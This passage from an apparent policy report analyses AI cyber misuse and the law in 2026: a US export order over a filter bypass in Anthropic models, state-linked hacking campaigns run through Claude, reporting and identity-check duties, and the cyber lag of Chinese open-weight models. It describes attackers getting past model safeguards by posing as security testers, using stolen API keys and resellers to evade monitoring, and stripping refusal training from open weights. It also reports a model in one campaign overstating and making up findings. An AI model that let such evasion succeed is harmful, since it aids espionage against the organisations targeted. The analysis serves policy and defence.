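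The essay also gives the government's best possible reply. A rival laboratory can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. If enough answers let a rival reproduce some of the model's abilities, selling answers starts to look like releasing the technology.

That argument is hard to reconcile with how the regulations treat ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule still excludes the running version, so the possibility of slow, partial copying does not make sharing it a release. Distillation is arguably a bigger threat than reverse engineering, and Congress or BIS could decide to treat it differently, but neither had done so when Lutnick sent the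 letter.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic, calling the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the order. He thought the government's case was clearest for controlling the weights. But the weights stay on the servers when customers use a model remotely, so controlling them would mainly affect a developer's foreign staff. The developer may need those people to fix the security problem.

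#### The 2025 rule on weights

The government had once made a rule for that, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, says the rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the weights control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure California later put in SB 53.

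The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally remove the entry on model weights until November 2026, although several accounts of the Anthropic order treat the rule as already repealed when the order was issued. The control on weights was therefore still law in June, though unenforced. Reviving it would have given the government a stronger legal basis for protecting the weights, but no basis for cutting off customers.

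#### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, five months before the letter, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, would add a category alongside exports for a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. The Commerce Secretary would first have to find that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

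Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein see the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today, since the House was unlikely to vote to grant a power BIS already had. The inference is fair, but a court would not have to accept it. Legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The old BIS opinions are better evidence because they show how the agency had read its own rules.

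Even if enacted, the bill would fill only part of the gap. It covers remote access to an item already "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" under the export act, so the government would still have to show that a model is one. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* lists the bill as referred to the Senate Banking Committee.

#### The Legion LegalTech case

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

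Its main argument was that the order went beyond what the export-control statute allows. It also invoked a law that protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from certain economic sanctions. The second argument looks weaker because that protection is part of the sanctions statute, and Lutnick cited two other powers in his letter.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on whether remote use of a model is an export, so the government can make the same claim again. A future order that lasts only a few weeks might also end before a judge rules.

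### Controls on hacking tools

Export law has rules written for hacking tools. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict tools for "intrusion software", which is roughly software that evades a device's defences to take data or make the device run someone else's instructions. The EU added the controls to its list of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) in 2014. The United States adopted its version in 2021, after security researchers objected that an earlier draft would cover their everyday tools.

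The lists cover systems and software "specially designed or modified" to generate, control or deliver malware, as well as technology for developing it, but they don't name the malware itself. The typical case is a company that sells governments a platform for planting spyware on phones.

A general model like Fable 5 is a poor fit because, although it can write intrusion software, Anthropic designed it for a wide range of other work. The argument is slightly better for Mythos 5, because Anthropic deliberately gave it fewer safeguards for security work, but removing a filter from a general model is still very different from designing a spyware platform.

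The fit is much closer for a small model that a security firm has retrained almost entirely for hacking. Such a model can fall outside both of the EU AI Act's main categories. A European firm could therefore have no duties under the Act's cyber-offence rules and still need an export licence to send the model to a customer in Dubai, though the licence requirement would not restrict supply to customers in Lyon.

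Rozenshtein suggests another legal argument, based on what a model writes. If a model gives a foreign user the information needed to develop a controlled hacking tool, that answer might itself be controlled technology, and the user has clearly received it. This avoids the question of whether the model was "released". But it would justify requiring a licence only for particular answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. To justify that broader restriction, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

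The older controls also exempt technology that people share to report a flaw or respond to an attack, and a US licence exception allows many sales of cybersecurity tools to most countries. Lutnick's first letter had no similar exception for defenders, and those at approved US organisations waited two weeks for one.

### Was the security case good enough?

Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 behind stronger filters, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The government was seriously concerned that a reliable way past the filters would give anyone with a subscription something close to Mythos 5. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

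Anthropic disputed almost all of this. It said the bypass had exposed only minor flaws and that weaker, commercially available models could find the same ones. In its later tests, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

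These tests come from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from them, but they are specific and other people can repeat them. The government published no evidence of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that accurately describes CAISI's view, it is hard to see how CAISI's work supported a worldwide shutdown.

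On this evidence, the Amazon report was a weak reason to act. Fable 5 may still have been unsafe, since a narrow bypass can be an early sign of a broader one, and Anthropic admits that it probably can't make any model completely resistant. The government may also have had classified information. But it lifted the controls once Anthropic had trained one new filter and made some promises about cooperation, which suggests that a smaller step would have been enough.

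Whether officials tried a smaller step first is still disputed. Sacks said they did, but a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. The four House members asked for the dates of each contact, which would do much to settle the dispute.

It is reasonable to suspect that the order was retaliation. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national-security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. However, the administration did ask OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order, and it negotiated a quick way out of the order for Anthropic.

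#### An order without a procedure

Anthropic objected mainly to the method. It says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Kessler confirmed that BIS had not put the letter through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments would have had a say in an ordinary licence application, even one to export a single chip. Anthropic got a less thorough review than that before it had to shut down a product that, by its own account, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

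The argument for this procedure is that it is fast. If a bypass really had given the public Mythos 5's abilities, a month of consultation would have been far too slow. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, accepts that the government needs to be able to respond to such risks, but argues that it has no standard way to evaluate them and no proportionate remedies. A rule could, for example, allow an immediate order for 72 hours and require evidence and a second agency's agreement to extend it.

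BIS could also have used a more orderly procedure without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown points to a temporary category on the control list in which BIS could publish the technical features that concern it. Every developer would then know whether its models were covered. Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, based on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass in the Amazon report would score very low on added ability. Officials might reasonably want someone other than the developers to do the scoring.

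Kessler's testimony also suggests that the federal review of new models may not be entirely voluntary. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he said that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting models, and that developers tempted to skip the executive order's review now know this. The head of BIS was in effect telling Congress that the government could use export controls to penalize developers who skip the review, although the order itself sets no penalty.

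### The November rule on chips

BIS returned to remote access on 19 November 2026, when it put into force a rule on chips. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they cannot import. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

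The licence applies to the physical shipment of chips, and the remote customer matters only as the purpose of that shipment. The rule is legally much safer than the Anthropic letter because it does not depend on the claim that remote use is an export. The same rule formally deleted the 2025 control on model weights, so BIS has not replaced the June order with a general rule for cyber-capable models on servers in the United States. A foreign customer's access to such a model still depends on whether BIS sends another letter.

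### What the order meant for Europe

European customers lost and regained access to Fable 5 on the same days as everyone else, but European defenders had to wait longer for Mythos 5. The exemption of 26 June restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, while four days later Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access for its international partners. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, wrote that the shutdown hurt defenders and angered Europeans.

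The order showed that a developer could be unable to obey both EU and US law, a problem for European regulators that the AI Act doesn't solve. The European Commission can now fine a developer that refuses to give it access to a systemic-risk model. But under an order like Lutnick's, a developer that gave Commission officials access without a licence would face what the letter called "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in the United States.

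The US export controls did not conflict with the Commission's powers in 2026, because Lutnick withdrew the controls a month before those powers began. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September. If the United States reimposed the controls, the Commission could still fine the developer, but a fine would not give its testers access to the model. The Commission would have to persuade the Commerce Department to issue a licence, or rely on what its testers had learned before the controls returned.

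## A state-directed attack with a commercial model, tested against each law

The June export order cut off customers around the world partly to keep two Anthropic models away from foreign intelligence services. By then, a foreign state had probably used an Anthropic product for spying. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign run through Claude Code, its commercial coding tool. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which the company published two months later, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002.

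The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. The human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as the move from scouting to attack and the choice of which data to take. They posed as employees of security firms doing authorised tests.

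The model often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities it didn't name. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking.

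### What outside researchers doubted

Several security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, who doubted that the attackers could get results from AI models that nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders could use to check their networks for the same attacker. CyberScoop reports that he also thought existing tools could do what Anthropic described.

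Later evidence has weakened the doubts about capability. By December 2026, AISI had seen models take over a well-built test network without human help. That does not prove that an older model did 80% to 90% of the work in September 2025, and outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic for that figure and for the link to the Chinese state.

The dispute has a limited effect on the legal analysis. If Beaumont and the others are right that people did more of the work, GTG-1002 was a more ordinary hacking campaign, and California's SB 53 is even less likely to cover it.

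### State-linked cases in 2026

Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a Russian case with better outside support. Anthropic calls the actor GTG-20006 and considers its work consistent with Russian state espionage. Anthropic also considers this attribution consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, Vicens and Baptista (2026) use the more cautious phrase "suspected Russia-linked".

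The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly Ukrainian and other European government bodies, embassies and companies that make military drones. It also broke into a North African government technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise. Microsoft had independently described one of the actor's methods in July.

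The attackers in that report's hacking cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, Anthropic's less restricted models. None of the cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, so an export order on those two models, Anthropic's strongest, would not have affected them.

A third case shows how hard it can be to decide whether a state is behind an attack. GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers, probably living in Changsha, who targeted about fifty organisations and scouted foreign government networks. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group collected material that matched the priorities of a state intelligence service, but Anthropic did not label the group state-sponsored. The students could have been working for an agency or a contractor, or building a portfolio. Anthropic warns that an attacker's skill no longer helps much in telling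 these possibilities apart, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that used to need a large team.

On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned of attacks on a broader scale. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reported that attackers had been running AI-assisted campaigns worldwide since at least October, against several critical infrastructure sectors as well as government and law enforcement. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that a Trump administration order tells agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The FBI did not identify the attackers or announce any arrests or charges, so states, criminals or both may be behind the campaigns.

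The warning describes the attackers' software and the traces it leaves in victims' networks. Those traces may not show which company's model the attackers used. If they don't, it is hard to apply any of the duties that AI laws place on developers.

### Before the attack

Suppose that a group like GTG-1002 ran the same campaign in December 2026 with a model that is on sale in the EU and California:

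| Rule | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer must assess and reduce the risk of misuse | Under the Code of Practice, it must keep looking for misuse | It must report a serious incident, if this is one |
| California's SB 53 | A large developer must follow its safety framework, which need not cover this attack | No specific duty | Probably no report |
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer may volunteer for a federal review | No duty | Prosecutors must give such cases priority |
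| US sanctions | The developer may not serve anyone the Treasury has blocked | The same | The Treasury may block the attackers |

#### What the AI Act would have required

Article 55 requires the developer to assess and reduce risks, so a successful attack doesn't prove that the developer broke the law. The Commission would have to look at how the developer had prepared. Under the Code, safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, and pretending to be a security tester is an obvious way to try. A developer that had tested its model against false identities and added account monitoring could defend its assessment much more easily than one that had never run such tests, even if the attackers still got through.

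How a developer counts misuse also matters. Alder, the invented company that accepted up to 25 successful attempts a year, would have stayed within its limit if GTG-1002 had broken into five organisations. But five intrusions into ministries and chemical companies can do far more harm than five thefts from small shops, so the AI Office could reasonably ask for a limit based on severity as well as the number of attempts.

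The Act offered much less in September 2025. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Anthropic did not say which version of Claude the group used, so the duties may not have applied yet. Even if they did, the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

#### Why SB 53 would probably miss it

SB 53 was not in force in September 2025 either. If the campaign took place today, it would still be hard to count as a catastrophic risk, because spying rarely kills people and it would be difficult to show more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The act's clause on cyberattacks also excludes those that people meaningfully supervise.

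GTG-1002 is a borderline case on supervision. In one example from Anthropic, the model worked for one to four hours, and an operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

In a lawsuit, the Attorney General could quote Anthropic's description of an attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", while the developer could quote an Anthropic heading that describes autonomous operations "with human supervision". The developer would probably win, because the operators' approvals decided whether each attack went ahead, and a few minutes can be enough for a meaningful decision.

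A developer could therefore leave campaigns like this one out of the framework that SB 53 requires. Anthropic has to consider such attacks anyway because it follows the EU's Code. A large American developer that did not sell in the EU would not have to.

### During the attack: who is the customer?

The AI Act, SB 53 and Executive Order 14409 do not require developers to check their customers' identities. The Code mentions vetted users only as one possible safeguard.

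US sanctions law comes closest to such a duty. An American company may not provide services to people or organisations that the Treasury has blocked, and the Treasury can fine a company that does so unknowingly. Developers therefore have good reason to check customers' names against the sanctions list. This catches a blocked company that signs up under its own name, but spies usually sign up under other names. GTG-1002 used Claude in 2025 even though Anthropic did not offer it in China.

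#### The American proposal for cloud companies

The US government once planned to require identity checks by companies that rent out computing power, rather than companies that offer AI models. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose such a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), issued under President Biden, would have required US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and allowed the department to restrict foreign hackers' use of US services.

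Lawfare reported in April 2024 that the draft rule also covered resellers of cloud services, and that cloud companies would have to report foreigners who trained large AI models on the companies' computers. The Commerce Department was expected to finish the rule that year but did not. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, still lists it as proposed.

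Experts disagreed about whether the identity checks would work. CSET supported them because they would help cloud companies spot potentially malicious customers, and recommended that the department start with that part alone. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF doubted that the checks would stop Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that got into US infrastructure with valid accounts. ITIF also worried that the paperwork would take staff away from finding attackers.

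ITIF's example is a strong argument against relying on identity checks alone, but a weaker one against having them at all. A check that a skilled agency can defeat may still stop a less careful contractor, and false identity documents can later become evidence.

The proposal would probably not have applied to GTG-1002's Claude accounts, because it covered rented infrastructure on which customers run software they choose, and Claude Code is a finished product. To cover the campaign, the government would have had to extend the rule to companies that sell access to models.

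The November 2026 rule on chips covers only large blocks of computing power, which a hacking group doesn't need if it buys access to somebody else's model. The rule does give data centre operators a reason to find out where their largest customers are headquartered, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to review their customer checks.

#### Checks by the developers themselves

Some developers have started to check identities without being legally required to, as OpenAI did for security work with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Intelligence Briefing's *Your Anonymous AI Usage Is Coming To An End*, Anthropic's planned identity requirement exempts business subscriptions and API access. A company cannot easily show an identity document for every employee and automated program that uses its account, but the exemption leaves a large gap because a hacking group can set up a company. Nationality is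 even harder to establish than identity, as Anthropic found in June.

Even a good check would mostly flag honest customers, because very few customers are spies. Take an invented developer with a million business accounts, 100 of which belong to state hackers. Its check catches half of the hackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- hackers flagged: 100 × 0.5 = 50
- honest customers flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = about 10,000

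Only about one flagged account in 200 belongs to a hacker. The developer would need a second step, such as human review, before closing any accounts. Checking only customers who want the strongest hacking capabilities would make the task much smaller, which is one argument for trusted-partner programmes.

#### Stolen and resold access

An identity check does not stop an attacker who uses someone else's account. Businesses usually connect their software to a model with an API key, a code that works like a password and charges the use to their account. Thieves look for keys that companies have accidentally exposed, then use or sell them.

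Anthropic found that one politically motivated hacker had run a month-long campaign against European parties and media using only stolen keys. In another case, criminals used one organisation's stolen key for about three weeks to attack others. The key's owner pays for the computing time, and the attack appears to come from the owner's account. Anthropic says the thieves took these keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems.

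Resellers make it even harder to trace a user. Some sell cheap access through stolen accounts and replace each account when it runs out. One group also cheated its buyers by sending their requests to a different model and stealing their account details. Even if a developer had verified the original customer perfectly, it would not know who was sending the requests.

Trusted-partner programmes have the same weakness. Anthropic reports that groups now try to get at restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access schemes. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. The harder a model is to buy, the more an attacker gains by breaking into one of the few organisations that have it. A rule that vets who a partner is, but not how well it protects its keys, would therefore leave the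 model exposed to attackers who steal those keys.

#### Watching for misuse

Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because the accounts' sustained activity triggered its detection systems, although only after the campaign had started. Monitoring can also catch a stolen key, for example when an account normally used to write accounting software suddenly starts probing foreign ministries.

The Code requires such monitoring, but no US law expressly does, though SB 53 holds a large developer to any monitoring it promises in its framework. Monitoring requires the developer's systems to examine customers' requests, which may contain confidential code or personal data. An authorised security tester can also look very much like an intruder. Vetted accounts help distinguish the two, because the developer can compare a tester's activity with the job the tester described.

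### After the attack: who must be told?

How each law applies depends on who was attacked and where. Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 a developer discovers that a state-directed group used its model to steal data from a chemical manufacturer in Germany and a software company listed on a US stock exchange. The developer tells both companies the same day.

| Who reports | To whom | Deadline in this example |
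|---|---|---|
| The developer, if it signed the Code and the breach is serious | The EU's AI Office | 12 December |
| The German company, if the incident is significant | The national cybersecurity authority | Early warning by 8 December, fuller notice by 10 December |
| The German company, if the theft puts people's personal data at risk | The data protection authority | 10 December |
| The US company, if the theft is material to investors | Investors, through a stock market filing | Four business days after it decides that the theft is material |
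| The developer, under SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably no duty |

The victims' deadlines come from older laws and would be the same if the attackers had used no AI. They start only once the victims know about the attack. In this example the victims know because the developer told them, but neither the AI Act nor the Code sets a deadline for telling victims. Anthropic voluntarily notified the organisations affected by GTG-1002. If a developer told only the AI Office, a victim might not find the intruder for months.

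The Act's definition of a serious incident also fits spying poorly, since the attackers usually try not to break anything. As with the Hugging Face break-in, stolen personal data would be the best ground for a report. If GTG-20006 had taken 300,000 identity records from an authority in Romania, a report would probably have been due. The theft from a North African authority is a much weaker case, because the definition refers to obligations under EU law. Plans for a fighter aircraft might contain no personal data, so their theft might not provide that ground for a report.

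The attack does not fit any of SB 53's four reportable events. One is a model deceiving its developer, but in this case the attackers deceived the model. The other three involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. Executive Order 14409 has no reporting duty, and the Treasury's clearinghouse deals with software flaws rather than attacks.

Anthropic took ten days to map the GTG-1002 campaign, so a report made within five days would have been incomplete, but it could have helped. Anthropic says it can only see how people use Claude. If the same group was also using another company's model, an authority with reports from both developers could have noticed, which neither developer could have done alone.

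### What the laws can do to the attacker

All the duties so far fall on developers and victims, and the AI Act imposes almost none on the people who ran the campaign. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems in so far as people use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation is involved. The exclusion also covers systems not on the EU market if someone uses their output in the EU exclusively for such purposes.

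That wording fits a foreign intelligence service well. The Act has no general ban on using AI to hack, so a lawyer would gain little even by winning the argument that stealing a chemical company's trade secrets is commercial and not a matter of national security.

Anthropic sells Claude for general use, so the exclusion doesn't remove its duties as a developer when one customer turns out to be a spy. The Act wouldn't cover a company that built a hacking system only for a defence ministry, but it would apply if the company sold the same system to banks. The exclusion also lets European governments use AI for their own intelligence work without answering to the AI Office.

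#### Criminal law

Breaking into a computer is already a crime in the United States and throughout the EU, with or without AI. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to "prioritize" prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer. It lists three existing laws, on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, and creates no new offence. The computer-crime law exempts authorised work by American agencies, but not by foreign ones.

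The people behind a state-directed attack are hard to arrest. In 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of the officers has stood trial. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged twelve more Chinese nationals, including two police officials and employees of i-Soon, a private company that sold hacking services to the state. Germany issued an arrest warrant in 2020, still outstanding, for a Russian military intelligence officer over the 2015 hack of its parliament.

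Prosecutors do better when a suspect travels abroad. Canada arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers steal aircraft designs, and a US court sentenced him to nearly four years in prison in 2016. Italian police arrested another Chinese suspect, Xu Zewei, in Milan in July 2025 at the US's request. Charges may therefore be more of a worry for a contractor or student like those in GTG-10007, who might want to work abroad, than for a career officer who never leaves the country.

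AI companies can help prosecutors because they may have records of what the attackers asked for and when. A stolen API key can also support a separate charge. But the order's instruction has so far produced no visible result against a foreign state's hackers. Miller (2026), in *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws*, reported in August that state attorneys general were applying privacy and consumer protection laws to AI incidents while the administration used export controls to pressure AI companies. Those powers work against companies in the United States but not against hackers in Changsha or Moscow.

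#### Sanctions

The EU has had sanctions for cyberattacks since 2019. It can freeze a listed person's assets, ban them from entering the EU, and forbid Europeans to provide them with money or economic resources. It first used these sanctions in July 2020, against six people and three organisations from China, Russia and North Korea. All member states have to agree to each listing, which takes time. The EU sanctioned the Russian officer wanted in Germany more than five years after the attack on the German parliament.

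The United States can act faster because the Treasury doesn't need any foreign government's consent. In January 2025, it sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company that it accused of supporting a Chinese state hacking group. Sanctions like these cut a company off from American banks, suppliers and AI developers. They hurt a contractor with foreign customers much more than one that works only for Chinese agencies.

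The Midnight Blizzard case is a useful test of what sanctions achieve. In April 2021, the United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for breaking into federal agencies through SolarWinds software, sanctioned Russian technology companies, and expelled ten people from Russia's diplomatic mission. If the link Anthropic draws is right, the same service was using Claude against Ukraine five years later, so the measures did not stop its work, though they may have made it more expensive.

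#### Diplomacy

Governments have sometimes obtained promises from other states to limit hacking. In September 2015, the United States and China agreed that neither would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. Security firms then saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American companies, although it is unclear how much of the drop came from the agreement rather than from changes inside the Chinese military. By 2018, US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

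The agreement never covered ordinary spying on governments, which both countries do. GTG-1002's attacks on chemical and technology companies might have fallen under it, depending on what the hackers wanted, but its attacks on governments would not have. A promise not to spy with AI would be harder to obtain and much harder to check.

### Security agencies or product rules

One view is that product law is the wrong way to deal with foreign spies. A developer has no warrants, informants or intercepted messages. If it can't tell whether a user is a contractor or a student, it is unlikely to identify the ministry that ordered an attack, and wrongly accusing a state could cause a diplomatic crisis. The EU treaties also leave national security to the member states. ITIF's concern about paperwork applies here too.

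Supporters of product rules can reply that no agency was watching the accounts GTG-1002 used. Anthropic could see the requests, identify the organisations in danger and close the accounts within days, while an agency could have charged someone years later. Developers also choose who gets access, what their models refuse and how long they keep records, and those choices matter whether the customer works for a state or is an ordinary criminal.

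These views are compatible if the law assigns developers and governments the tasks each can do. A developer can see that a customer is attacking a ministry without knowing that the customer works for Beijing. The law could require developers to watch for attacks, keep the relevant records and warn victims promptly, while governments decide who was responsible and how to respond. EU law already imposes much of the developer's share, though it sets no deadline for warning victims. US law leaves most of that share to developers' own promises.

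This arrangement works only while the attacker needs the developer's service. A group that loses its Claude accounts can switch to a downloaded model, whose developer can neither see how it is used nor cut off access.

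## Open-weight models from China and the limits of both systems

On 4 November 2026 Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model that anyone can download. A hacking group that copies the files doesn't need an account, so Moonshot can't see the group's requests or cut off its access if it misuses the model. If Moonshot later discovers a serious danger, it can delete the files from its own page but can't recall the copies on other people's computers.

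Most of the safeguards in EU and US policy work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. Vetted access and account monitoring under the Code of Practice both depend on that, and so did the export order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. Refusals do travel with the weights, because the developer trains them into the model. But people who have the weights can often undo that training easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

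### Free to download, expensive to run

Moonshot calls its Kimi K3.1 Pro model "3T-class", meaning it has about three trillion parameters (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 3,000 gigabytes. Holding them in memory would require at least 22 Nvidia H200s, which are data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each.

A state agency can buy that hardware. A small criminal gang would probably rent access from a hosting company, which could monitor the gang's requests and close its account. But the AI Act places the systemic-risk duties on the model's provider, normally its developer. A company that only hosts somebody else's model usually isn't the provider, so those rules don't require it to look for misuse, even though it is best placed to notice it.

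The hardware needed for any given level of ability also becomes less demanding quickly. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year.

### How far behind are they?

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on what researchers measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index of general ability that scores older and newer models on the same scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model,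 Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Open-weight models seem to be further behind closed models in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on a cyber version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Beijing company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI published that estimate on 16 October, before Moonshot released the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights.

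Two governments have run their own tests. In July, AISI tested GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, on 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network. The model matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but only those from almost seven months earlier on the simulated attack. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it relies on fewer tests.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result by a different method. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and statistically combined the results of several cyber benchmarks. It judged GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

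AISI published the newest test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), on 8 December. It compares the two models on three simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. The Kimi weights came out just under five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | What the test covered | Gap |
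|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three simulated networks | About 5 months |

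A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, a model six and a half months behind can handle tasks only about 40% as long. On a CAISI test of writing exploits for known browser flaws, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

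Defenders can also use the gap to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare. In early September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which took over AISI's Zero Energy network. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar ability could appear between January and April 2027. This projection is rough because a large advance in closed models may take longer to copy than a small one.

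#### What attackers can already do

An open-weight model can be dangerous without matching the best closed model. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It worked from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Closed models may have been able to do this earlier, but their developers could have monitored for such use.

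In its November report on the rise in AI-assisted attacks, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre attributed their lower cost mainly to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin reported. The software was originally meant for authorised security tests. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

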